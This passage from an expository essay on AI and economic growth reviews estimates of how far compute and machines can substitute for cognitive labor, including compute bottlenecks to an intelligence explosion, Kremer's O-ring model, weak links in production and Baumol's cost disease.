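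The split could explain why factory studies tend to find complements while some economy-wide studies find substitutes. Aum and Shin attribute two thirds of the fall in labor's share of Korean income between 1990 and 2018 to software. As software improved, firms used it in place of workers and raised their markups. Production also shifted toward software-intensive firms, which already had lower labor shares. Cheaper equipment had little effect.

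Jerbashian found the same pattern in a panel of European countries. Labor and traditional capital are complements, but labor is a substitute for a bundle of information technology and intellectual property. The σ he calculates for labor and all capital has been rising, probably because that bundle now makes up a larger share of capital.

Neither study measured whether software can replace machines. A program that can do a bookkeeper's job can't necessarily replace a lathe. The figure for equipment and labor is closer to a comparison of machines and cognitive work, but it treats a machinist's manual work and a planner's cognitive work as one input. Jerbashian's bundle also blurs the distinction between machines and cognitive work, because information technology includes computers, which are machines.

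An older line of research divides workers, rather than capital, into types. Krusell and colleagues argued in 2000 for capital-skill complementarity, the idea that equipment replaces unskilled workers but makes skilled ones more productive. Growiec and colleagues read skilled work as roughly cognitive and unskilled work as roughly physical. On that reading, their model predicts the same pattern for an economy where people do all the cognitive work, with machines replacing physical labor but still requiring people to direct them.

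However, skill is a poor measure of how cognitive a job is. A surgeon is highly skilled and works with their hands, while a call-center worker may earn little for a job that is almost entirely cognitive. A skilled worker also has hands to use in any task, unlike an AI system. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) applies the older idea in a model of AI by assuming that traditional capital complements cognitive labor more strongly than it complements manual labor. This assumption only ranks the two elasticities of substitution, which could both be above 1 or both be below 1.

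These results suggest an indirect argument. If skilled people and machines are complements, and AI does the work of skilled people, then AI and machines are probably complements too. This is plausible over the range of the data, but it depends on the assumption that a very large amount of cheap thinking would serve the same purposes as the small amount of expensive thinking that firms buy now.

### Chips and researchers

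AI research comes closer to a direct test. Almost all of its labor is cognitive, and its main physical capital is chips, which supply the computation, or compute, for training models and running experiments. The answer also bears on whether a software intelligence explosion could happen. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve the algorithms behind AI, and the better systems would improve them again, so progress would speed up with no additional chips. If researchers and compute are complements, a lack of compute for experiments could stop the process.

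Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the possibility of an explosion depends heavily on σ. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows but research compute doesn't. If σ is below 1, total research effort approaches a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate without end only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would eventually set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, adding researchers can raise total effort without limit, and an explosion requires only that effort grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

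They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ by comparing changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute, much as other economists do for factories. Their first specification uses raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning training runs about as large as those behind the newest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

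Both results come from the rise in compute's share of the laboratories' spending. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. If firms spend a larger share of their budget on an input as it gets cheaper, they must be using it in place of something else, so raw compute looks like a substitute for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Firms that devote more of their budget to an input even as its relative price rises must be unable to do without it, so near-frontier experiments look like a complement to labor.

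The choice between the specifications therefore depends on whether researchers need computation in general or experiments near the size of the newest models. Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either. The first specification has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if that specification were correct.

The second estimate has a serious weakness in its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, so it is hard to estimate how well another input can replace them. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

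The ratio is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources evidently define research compute differently. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the estimates of σ would not be affected, but no one knows whether the ratio has been stable.

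The raw-compute result is fragile too. The estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89, which would make compute and labor complements. The estimates for near-frontier experiments range from −0.77 to 0.13 across the variants, always well below 1. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Cunningham, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

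### Would compute hold back millions of AI researchers?

Before these estimates existed, researchers at Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7 for manufacturing, taken from an early version of Oberfield and Raval's work, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reconstructs the calculation. If researchers and compute have equal weight in a CES function, a σ of 0.7 means that even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make algorithms improve at most about six times faster. The published estimates of σ that Davidson considers imply maximum speeds between 2 and 100 times today's.

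Davidson gives several reasons to think σ is higher in AI research. One is that economists' estimates describe what happens when firms hire more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and intelligence and speed matter a great deal in research. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. This is a small sample of opinions, but the general point is sound, since the factory data contain nothing comparable to a workforce that keeps getting more intelligent.

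In AI research, σ may also reach its long-run value sooner than in manufacturing, where firms must first adopt methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks. That seems too optimistic for methods that researchers can test only with long experiments, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run.

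The most important objection is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Better software would then increase both cognitive labor and the number of experiments, but the bottleneck argument holds only if one of them stays fixed.

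A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number because the newest models grow to use the same compute. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The number of possible near-frontier experiments has therefore fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero, but less of a problem for a σ of 0.5, because staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, which could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

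Small experiments might also replace large ones, if researchers can use them to predict what will work at full size. The evidence somewhat favors the skeptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms have become about 2.5 times more efficient each year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times for small ones. A laboratory that ran only small experiments might miss some of the progress.

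Davidson's last step is the least convincing. Davidson considers what abundant researchers could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, and finds a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible and one below 30 times doubtful. From this Davidson infers that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. But the maximum speed is what's in dispute, so this derives σ from a guess about the answer. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

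Within Davidson's range, the exact value makes little difference until cognitive labor has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute would slow only the later stages of an explosion. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson also notes that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of a smaller-scale experiment, so even if Davidson is right about AI research, thinking may not replace machines as easily in manufacturing.

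### Experiments that could measure it

Whitfill and Anson Ho have proposed experiments to test the question directly. One would randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and measure how much each group improved its algorithms. Another would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. The result would bear directly on the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications. A test at the largest scale would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

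Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomize how much labor and compute each team receives, possibly using AI systems in place of human staff to save money. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. A doubling is probably too small to ask about, since the gains from it would be similar whether σ is high or low. Asking about a hundredfold increase would better distinguish between these cases.

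The laboratories' compute budgets may soon provide better evidence, because AI systems that do research also need chips. When a laboratory uses computing time to write code with AI, it has less left for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that AI used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish such figures, which almost none do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of the same process, leaves most of the roles of compute to future research.

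Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the feedback without knowing σ. They roughly calculate that, since coding agents arrived, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has made AI research about 9 percent more productive. If that figure reached 15 percent, progress would keep accelerating even if compute and human staff stopped growing. The figure has been rising, but if σ is low, it will fall again once the number of AI researchers outgrows the compute available for their experiments.

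## Why can one weak step hold back a whole product?

An input can limit output because there is too little of it, as may be true of compute in AI research. A step can also limit output because it is done badly. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. One of the cheapest of its thousands of components, a rubber seal called an O-ring, had failed in the cold.

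Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of production after that seal. Expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

where n is the number of tasks, with one worker for each, and k is capital. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. The symbol ∏ stands for multiplying the qualities of all n tasks. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone whose work always takes 5 percent off the value.

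The qualities of the steps multiply, so small failings compound. If ten steps each succeed 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the products come out right. If one of the ten succeeds only half the time, that share drops to about 46 percent. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise it only to 50 percent, while restoring the weak step to 99 percent would bring it back to about 90 percent.

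The firm can't solve this by assigning more people to the weak step. Two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one, and the formula doesn't include a second chef at the same task. The firm could open a second kitchen, but it would need another set of waiters, ovens and ingredients, and the same share of meals would go wrong.

This assumption is weaker where someone can check the work easily. If ten independent attempts at a design each have an even chance of being right, all ten will fail only about once in a thousand times. A firm that can recognize a good design can get one from mediocre designers, or from a mediocre AI system that it runs many times. But if the firm can only check a design by building and testing it, every attempt uses machine time.

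Mistakes also waste more work when they happen late in production. In one variant of Kremer's model, work passes through stages and workers throw out spoiled items as they go. Suppose there are ten stages that take equal work. If the first stage fails half the time, the work behind each good product rises by only about a tenth, but if the last stage fails that often, the work doubles. The best workers therefore belong at the end. Rembrandt, for example, painted the faces and hands after assistants had done the canvas and most of the figure.

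### Why good workers end up with good workers

An extra bit of quality from worker i adds

$$\frac{\partial E(y)}{\partial q_i} = k^{\alpha}\, nB \prod_{j \neq i} q_j$$

to output, which is more when the coworkers are better. Firms that already have good workers therefore bid the most for another one. Suppose two-person firms hire from a pool of two workers with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.6. Pairing like with like gives 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17, and mixed pairs give 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. Sorting wins for any two qualities a and b, because a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)².

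Sorting also magnifies small differences. In a ten-task firm where everyone is 1 percent better, output is about 10 percent higher, even before the firm gives its better workers more capital. By the same logic, AI systems that almost never made mistakes would be worth most to firms whose machines and remaining workers were already reliable.

### When the problem is too little of something

A sock factory needs thread, knitting machines, spare parts, electricity and a license to operate, and plenty of one barely makes up for a lack of another. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones 2010; journal version 2011) models such inputs as complements in a CES formula. It sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5 between the goods that firms buy from one another. For final goods it sets σ at 3 because consumers are more flexible, and someone without a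 computer game can watch television or ride a bike.

How much a weak link reduces output depends on whether the economy can move resources to it. The table applies the CES formula to ten equally important tasks, one of which becomes ten times less productive.

| σ between tasks | Output if labor and capital stay where they are | Output if they move to where they help most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% of normal | 53% of normal |
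| 0.5 | 53% | 68% |
| 1 | 79% | 79% |

Even with no substitution, the economy keeps about half its output by moving more people and machines to the bad task. Jones makes the general point that the worst problems with weak links stay limited when resources can move. An economy with time to adjust is closer to the right column than to the left one, which is what the talk of chains and weakest links suggests.

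A weak step does more damage when its output is used to make other goods. Expensive electricity raises the cost of banking and construction. That makes it harder to finance and build the next hydroelectric dam, so electricity stays expensive. If these intermediate goods make up half the value of output, an initial loss of productivity causes a further loss half as large, then another a quarter as large, and so on, until the total is twice the initial loss. Including lost investment raises the total to three times the initial loss.

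Jones illustrates this with thieves who take half of everything and carry it abroad. They steal half the steel, then half the cars made from the remaining steel, then half the pizzas that the remaining cars deliver. Income falls to an eighth of what it would be without theft, whereas in a model without intermediate goods it would fall only to about a third.

Even with a multiplier of three, one good reform might not make a poor country rich. Production steps are complementary, so fixing one or two weak links does little if several others remain. Free cognitive labor would fix many weak links at once, but only those that consist of thinking.

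### A limit on quality is not a limit on quantity

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Economists use the term for two different ceilings and often cite Kremer for both. Jones and Tonetti, for example, call their tasks weak links in the sense of both Kremer and Jones.

In Kremer's formula, doubling the quality of any one step doubles output, whatever the quality of the others. This is the σ = 1 case, which puts no ceiling on output by itself. Output is limited only because a step's quality, q, cannot exceed 1, which means perfect. A firm whose ten steps each succeed 99 percent of the time can therefore gain at most about 11 percent from better work.

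In a weak-link model, a firm can keep increasing the amount of one task without reaching a maximum equivalent to perfection, but the scarcer tasks limit output. Kremer's model also has this kind of limit, because each unit of the product needs every task done once. Jones is referring to this requirement when describing Kremer's inputs as combining in fixed proportions.

The ceilings have different remedies. A firm that loses half its products to mistakes can start twice as many, if it can afford the materials. It can also design a better product, which raises B, the value of flawless work. Cheap cognitive labor would help it improve the design and prevent mistakes. A firm that is short of furnace time gains nothing from making its other steps flawless. It needs another furnace or a method that uses the furnace less, and the steel shop that Hendel and Spiegel studied found several such methods.

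Evidence for one ceiling is therefore not evidence for the other. The Challenger accident shows how much damage one faulty part can do, but it doesn't help us estimate whether the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive labor and physical capital is 0.5 or 0.9.

### What people do with the time that machines free

Automation itself moves some resources to the weak links, because it frees people's time. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When machines take over some tasks, the worker spends longer on each of the others and does them better. In the version Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the quality of a task is proportional to the hours the worker gives it. If machines take over five of ten tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the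 other five, so output rises even if the machines are only a little more than half as good as the worker was.

When only part of a job is automated, the remaining human tasks become more valuable, so workers can earn more. David Autor made a similar argument in 2015, which *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. Imas adds that jobs can still disappear if customers buy little more when prices fall. A job with only a few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, is also at risk, because one machine might take over nearly all of it.

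The effect on output depends on what limits the remaining tasks. The table compares three possibilities for a worker with ten tasks, assuming the machines do their tasks as well as the worker did and are never in short supply.

| What limits the remaining tasks | Output after machines take 5 of 10 tasks | Output after machines take 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality grows with time spent, without limit | 32 times as much | 10 times |
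| Quality starts at 99% and cannot pass 100% | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |
| Each unit takes a fixed amount of time per task | 2 times | 10 times |

The 32-fold gain comes from multiplying five doublings of quality, which is possible only because the formula sets no upper limit on quality. In practice, someone who already gets a task right 99 times in 100 can barely improve by concentrating on it. The bottom row is probably the best guide to physical work such as fitting pipes, where a person who does half as many of the tasks in each unit can finish twice as many units.

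*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, includes this effect on quantity. By default, workers in the model move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which loosens the bottleneck. If each worker can instead do only one task, the tasks that machines cannot do hold back output much more.

Workers displaced by AI could move into manual work, which weakens the bottleneck argument, but only up to a point. Growiec and colleagues put cognitive work at 64 percent of American labor. If AI did all of it, and everyone it displaced were able and willing to do manual work, the supply of manual labor would grow to about 2.8 times its current size. That would be a large gain, but it could happen only once, and it would not increase the supply of furnaces or machine tools.

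Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, found a modest version of the effect in four Singapore supermarkets. Cashiers rotated between ordinary counters and counters where a machine took the payment. They scanned items more than 10 percent faster at the machine counters, and the slower cashiers improved the most. At the ordinary counters, cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments, which suggests that both tasks drew on the same limited effort. Gong and Png could not fully rule out that different customers chose different counters, and they measured speed, not quality. Their result supports the idea that automating one task improves another, though the gain was far smaller than 32-fold.

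Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable, even if the machines improve smoothly. Small gains from AI so far are therefore weak evidence that later gains will be small.

### Do countries look like chains?

Kremer cites Gregory Clark's research on early twentieth-century cotton mills. One worker in New England did as much work as 2.3 workers in Germany and nearly six in India, China or Japan, although mills worldwide used the same equipment. The O-ring model can produce such a gap from small differences in skill. With 100 tasks, workers who were just under 2 percent better at each would produce six times as much. With ten tasks, they would have to be about 20 percent better at each.

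But nobody knows how many tasks a cotton mill has. Kremer notes that a waiter's job could count as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three with a quality of about 0.99 each. This leaves so much freedom in choosing n, the number of tasks, that the model can fit almost any gap between countries.

Kremer's other evidence is similarly suggestive. Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local branches, as we would expect if good workers end up together. Rich countries make aircraft and poor ones make textiles, which fits the idea that complicated products need reliable workers. Kremer concedes that each fact could have other causes but argues that together they make the model relevant. That seems fair, but none of these facts is a test the model could easily have failed.

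The evidence for Jones's multiplier is better. Across 35 countries, intermediate goods made up an average of 53 percent of the value of output, with no obvious difference between rich and poor countries. Grobovšek (2011), in *Development Accounting with Intermediate Goods*, adds that these goods are relatively expensive in poor countries, and uses a growth model to show that producing them inefficiently greatly reduces productivity.

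It is harder to tell from such data whether σ is below 1. Using measured differences between factories in the United States, China and India, Jones simulated a rich country and a poor one. With σ at 0.5, intermediate goods raised the income gap between them from 4.7-fold to 29-fold. The real gaps in 2000 were smaller, at 8.9-fold for China and 14.6-fold for India, and Jones suspects errors in the factory data. Intermediate goods multiplied the simulated gap by 6.2 with σ at 0.5, by 5.5 with σ at 1 and by 6.8 with σ near 0. These results are too similar to show which value is right, so the case for complements still rests mostly on the direct estimates.

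### Essential steps and customary ones

A step is a weak link only if the product loses most of its value without it and producers have no other way to get the same result in the time available. Many steps that look essential don't meet both conditions. Even the space shuttle's O-ring seal failed because managers launched in unusual cold. The same seal might have held on a warmer day, so delaying the launch could have substituted for a better seal.

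CheXNet, an AI model from 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, yet demand for radiologists is at a record high, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In lecture slides from 2026, Jones explains this as a case of weak links, since radiologists do more than read scans and automating most of their tasks can raise the value of the rest.

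But West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, points out that the law bars patients from using AI in place of a radiologist. While a legal requirement is in force, it holds back output as much as a missing machine would, but a legislature can remove it without building anything. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a comment that Willison quotes, knows of no task at which radiologists still beat AI and doubts that a list of tasks fully describes a job. If he is right, researchers who sort tasks into automated and not automated may overlook some of the steps that hold back output.

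A step can also stay with people because of the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which AI can do several steps in a row while a person checks only the last result. Giving a middle step to a person would break the run and add another check, so the firm may leave it to AI even if people do it better. But a single AI step among human ones needs its own check, and if that isn't worth the effort, the firm may give the step to a person.

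Their data fit this account. Similar steps appear in many workflows, and AI is more likely to do such a step in workflows where it also does the neighboring steps. Demirer and colleagues used a language model to order the steps in part of the data, but they found the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had documented. The fact that people still do a step is therefore poor evidence that it needs a person. As AI takes over runs of neighboring steps, some apparent bottlenecks could disappear together.

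Firms can work around a weak physical step too. When McDonald's opened in Russia, it could not buy good enough beef there and was not allowed to import any, so it arranged its own production. Kremer notes that a firm that makes its own inputs avoids unreliable suppliers but has to complete more steps itself, so more can go wrong.

### Damage is easier than improvement

Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they may speed up the risks Jones warns of, such as an attack on the financial system or a virology lab. An attacker needs to break only one link, while growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

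The CES formula has the same asymmetry. With ten equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in one task raises output by 10 percent, while a tenfold decrease cuts it by 47 percent. In the O-ring model, halving the quality of two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75 percent. Kremer adds that the payoff to skill in every other task also falls by 75 percent, so people have less reason to train, which lowers output further.

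The risk is greatest where a link has few alternatives. Jones's example is the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The ability to move resources protects an economy from a slow decline in one sector, but it offers little protection in the first days after an attack, because people need time to retrain and factories need time to retool. Wars and trade embargoes provide evidence of how much of the loss remains after they have done so.

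## What is Baumol's cost disease, and how much has it slowed growth?

A step can hold back an economy just by improving more slowly than the others. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, used this idea to explain why theaters, orchestras, and opera and dance companies were always short of money in a country that kept getting richer. American output per hour of work had risen about 2 percent a year for half a century. A car maker that raises wages by 2 percent a year can pay for the raises by making 2 percent more cars per hour each year. An orchestra can't offset the same raises this way, because its product is the musicians' playing itself.

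The best-known example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which still takes four musicians a combined three hours of labor. Their pay has to roughly keep up with pay elsewhere, or too few people would become musicians. The cost of a concert therefore keeps rising relative to the cost of a car. Economists now call this Baumol's cost disease.

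Recordings might weaken this argument, because they let millions of people hear the same three hours of work. Peter Albin, an economist who reviewed *Performing Arts*, thought that broadcasting and records hurt live music by competing with it for customers and pushing up the pay of its support staff. But he also saw that they might help to pay for it, since many musicians already earned money from both. How much recordings relieve the problem depends on whether listeners will substitute a record for a concert.

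### A fast sector and a slow sector

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the case of the performing arts into a model of a whole economy. It has two sectors, and labor is the only cost. Output per worker is constant in the slow sector and grows at a rate r in the fast one:

$$Y_1 = aL_1, \qquad Y_2 = bL_2e^{rt}$$

Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of the slow and fast sectors, L₁ and L₂ are their numbers of workers, t is time in years, and a and b are constants. Workers can change jobs, so both sectors pay the same wage, which also grows at the rate r from a starting level W. The cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker:

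$$C_1 = \frac{We^{rt}}{a}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{W}{b}, \qquad \frac{C_1}{C_2} = \frac{b}{a}\,e^{rt}$$

Rising productivity offsets rising wages in the fast sector but not in the slow sector, so the slow sector's relative cost rises without limit. This result does not depend on what consumers want.

Where people work does depend on consumers. Suppose they keep buying the two products in the same proportions. They might do so because the slow product is hard to replace, because they want more of it as they get richer, or because the government subsidizes it. The slow sector then employs a growing share of the total workforce L, and the growth rate g of total output falls:

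$$\frac{L_1}{L} = \frac{Ke^{rt}}{1+Ke^{rt}}, \qquad g = \frac{r}{1+Ke^{rt}}$$

K is the initial number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker. The growth rate equals the fast sector's productivity growth multiplied by its share of the workforce.

In a simple example, two sectors start out equal, and productivity grows 3 percent a year in one and not at all in the other. Total output grows 1.5 percent a year at first. After 50 years, a worker in the fast sector produces about 4.5 times as much as before, so the slow sector's product has become about 4.5 times as expensive relative to the fast sector's. About 82 percent of workers are now in the slow sector, and total output grows about 0.5 percent a year. After a century it grows 0.14 percent a year, although the fast sector's productivity still grows 3 percent.

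Output of both products has risen 64 percent after those 50 years. It can never rise more than 100 percent, because the slow sector started with half of the workers and can at most employ all of them.

The next table drops the assumption of fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how readily consumers replace the slow product with the fast one. Growth is the average of the two products' growth rates, weighted by spending.

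| σ between the slow and fast products | Workers in the slow sector after 50 years | Growth rate after 50 years | Total output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.5% | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 68% | 1.0% | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 18% | 2.5% | 2.7 times |

The relative cost of the slow product rises 4.5-fold in every row, but growth slows only if σ is below 1. When σ is 1, consumers cut back on the slow product just enough to keep its share of their spending constant, and no workers need to move. When it is above 1, consumers switch away from the slow product fast enough that growth speeds up.

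Baumol gave examples of both outcomes. Families kept paying for college as it got more expensive, because many attractive jobs required a degree. But hardly anyone still built stately houses, which need a large staff to run, and handmade furniture had become a luxury.

### What makes an activity slow

Baumol thought productivity grew slowly in some activities because of the role labor plays in them. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can reduce them. In teaching, the labor is close to being the product, and parents judge a school partly by how few pupils each teacher has. Much the same is true of police patrols and hospital care. Baumol therefore expected city budgets to keep growing even without waste or corruption. But he called the difference a matter of degree, since even a professor saves time by flying to a distant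 lecture.

Baumol counted retailing among the slow activities, despite supermarkets and self-service. But according to figures in Jones and Tonetti, total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) in American retailing grew 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, compared with an average of 1.2 percent for all private business since 1950. An activity can therefore leave the slow sector when someone finds a new way to organize it, so today's slow activities may not be the ones that hold back growth in thirty years.

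### How well the model fits American industries

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2006; journal version 2008) tested these predictions on American industries between 1948 and 2001. Industries whose productivity grew one percentage point more slowly had prices that rose almost one point faster, as the cost formula implies, and output that grew about three quarters of a point more slowly. Outside manufacturing, industries with fast productivity growth also tended to add fewer hours and jobs.

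The match between productivity and prices is weaker evidence for the cost disease than it looks, because statisticians calculate an industry's output by dividing its sales by its prices. If they miss an improvement in the quality of hospital care, they overstate hospitals' price growth and understate their productivity growth by the same amount. Such errors would produce a one-for-one relationship even without the cost disease, though they are unlikely to explain the whole relationship.

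The output figure suggests how strong the slowdown might be. If an industry's sales volume rises by three quarters of a point when its prices fall by one point relative to others, its share of spending shrinks slightly. A σ of 0.75 between the products of different industries would produce roughly this result. In the example with two equal sectors, this σ would put 59 percent of workers in the slow sector after 50 years and reduce growth from 1.5 to 1.2 percent, a much milder decline than with fixed proportions. This is a loose interpretation because growing demand can also raise productivity.

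Nordhaus found that the shift toward industries with slow productivity growth reduced overall growth in productivity in the second half of the twentieth century. Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol’s Cost Disease*, estimates that the effect on aggregate productivity growth is minor and matters less as countries develop. The long-run record also shows little sign of a severe slowdown. In a chart from Jones, average American income has grown about 2 percent a year since 1880, even though services have employed a growing share of the workforce. Either the disease is mild, or faster progress elsewhere has offset it.

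### Slow industries that supply other firms

Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, objected that growth has to slow only if the industries with slow productivity growth sell to consumers. He compared two imaginary economies that both make cars. In one, everyone who doesn't make cars cuts hair. Overall productivity growth there is the average of the two industries' growth rates, weighted by employment, so it falls as workers move from cars to haircuts.

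In the other economy, everyone who doesn't make cars provides business services, such as accounting, and only the car makers buy them. Consumers want nothing but cars, so the growth of car output is the only growth that counts:

$$g = q_{\text{cars}} + s\,q_{\text{services}}$$

Here s is the share of workers in business services, and the two q's are productivity growth rates. The rate for cars is the growth in the number of cars a manufacturer gets from the same labor and services. Progress in car making raises the output from both inputs, so it counts in full however few people work in car factories. Progress in business services adds to this, and its contribution is greater when that industry is larger.

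Suppose an economy has two industries. Productivity grows 2 percent a year in carmaking and 1 percent in the other industry, whose share of workers rises from 10 to 50 percent. Overall productivity growth falls from 1.9 to 1.5 percent if the other industry is haircuts, but rises from 2.1 to 2.5 percent if it is business services.

Growth speeds up in this way only if productivity in business services rises at least a little and workers move into that industry. In Oulton's model, they move only if σ between labor and purchased services is above 1 in car making. Between 1950 and 1996, the share of working hours in finance and business services rose from 3 or 4 percent to about 13 percent in Britain, France and the United States. A σ above 1 would produce this shift, although demand from consumers and foreign buyers may explain some of it.

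Oulton calculated that British total factor productivity grew 0.94 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 with industries weighted by their sizes in 1995, but only 0.85 percent with their sizes in 1979. The expansion of finance and business services added 0.08 percentage points. This effect is small, but under the usual argument it should have been negative. The American evidence is less favorable, because measured productivity in finance, insurance and real estate fell between 1977 and 1991. Oulton suspects that official statistics underestimate the output of such industries.

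Baumol accepted the objection, telling the economist Alan Krueger in a 2001 interview that Oulton was "absolutely right." But Hartwig and Krämer (2019) tested Oulton's argument against a database of industry productivity in Europe and elsewhere. They concluded that his logic is sound but doesn't fit the data, in which the shift to services lowered productivity growth. Baumol's original argument still applies to the many services that are sold to households.

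Oulton's result is also less reassuring about AI than it seems, because it assumes that progress in car making raises the productivity of both labor and services, whereas cheap AI would multiply only the cognitive input. If a manufacturer also needs physical work from a supplier whose output grows slowly, and σ between thinking and that physical work is below 1, the manufacturer's output will eventually grow only as fast as the supplier's. This happens even though the supplier sells to firms rather than consumers.

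### More expensive but still affordable

In a 1967 article, Baumol warned that many services with slow productivity growth would shrink or pass to amateurs. He later became more optimistic. According to a summary from NYU Stern, society will always be able to afford these services, because the productivity growth that makes them relatively expensive also makes people richer.

In the two-sector example, a concert costs 4.5 times as much relative to manufactured goods after 50 years, but wages have risen just as much. Someone on the average wage therefore works as long as before to pay for a ticket, and less than a quarter as long to pay for a manufactured product.

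A projection in Policy Options shows health care taking a little over 60 cents of every dollar by 2105. If incomes measured in other goods quadrupled by then, the remaining 40 cents would still buy 60 percent more of those goods than people's entire income buys today.

The reply is convincing for society as a whole but not for every household. People whose pay lags behind the average find concerts, colleges and hospitals harder to afford, a problem that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) connects to rising income inequality. Governments also have to keep raising taxes to provide the same services. And the reply concerns only affordability, while a society that can pay for everything it used to buy may still be growing very slowly.

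### What computers have earned

Computers are the closest precedent for cheap thinking, because they made one kind of information processing very cheap. If they had been good substitutes for everything else, their share of income should have grown. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent despite the enormous growth in computing power. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computers and other inputs is below 1.

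But the decline is too small to suggest that σ is far below 1. Suppose computing became 100 times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000. With a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use between tasks, computing's share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to less than 0.2 percent. A drop to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.92, and a larger fall in price would put σ even closer to 1.

Both values can be right, because the 0.92 figure also reflects the new tasks that firms gave computers during those years. That figure is probably the better guide to what AI will earn, since AI is taking on new tasks too, but it doesn't separate the substitution of computers for clerks from their substitution for other machines.

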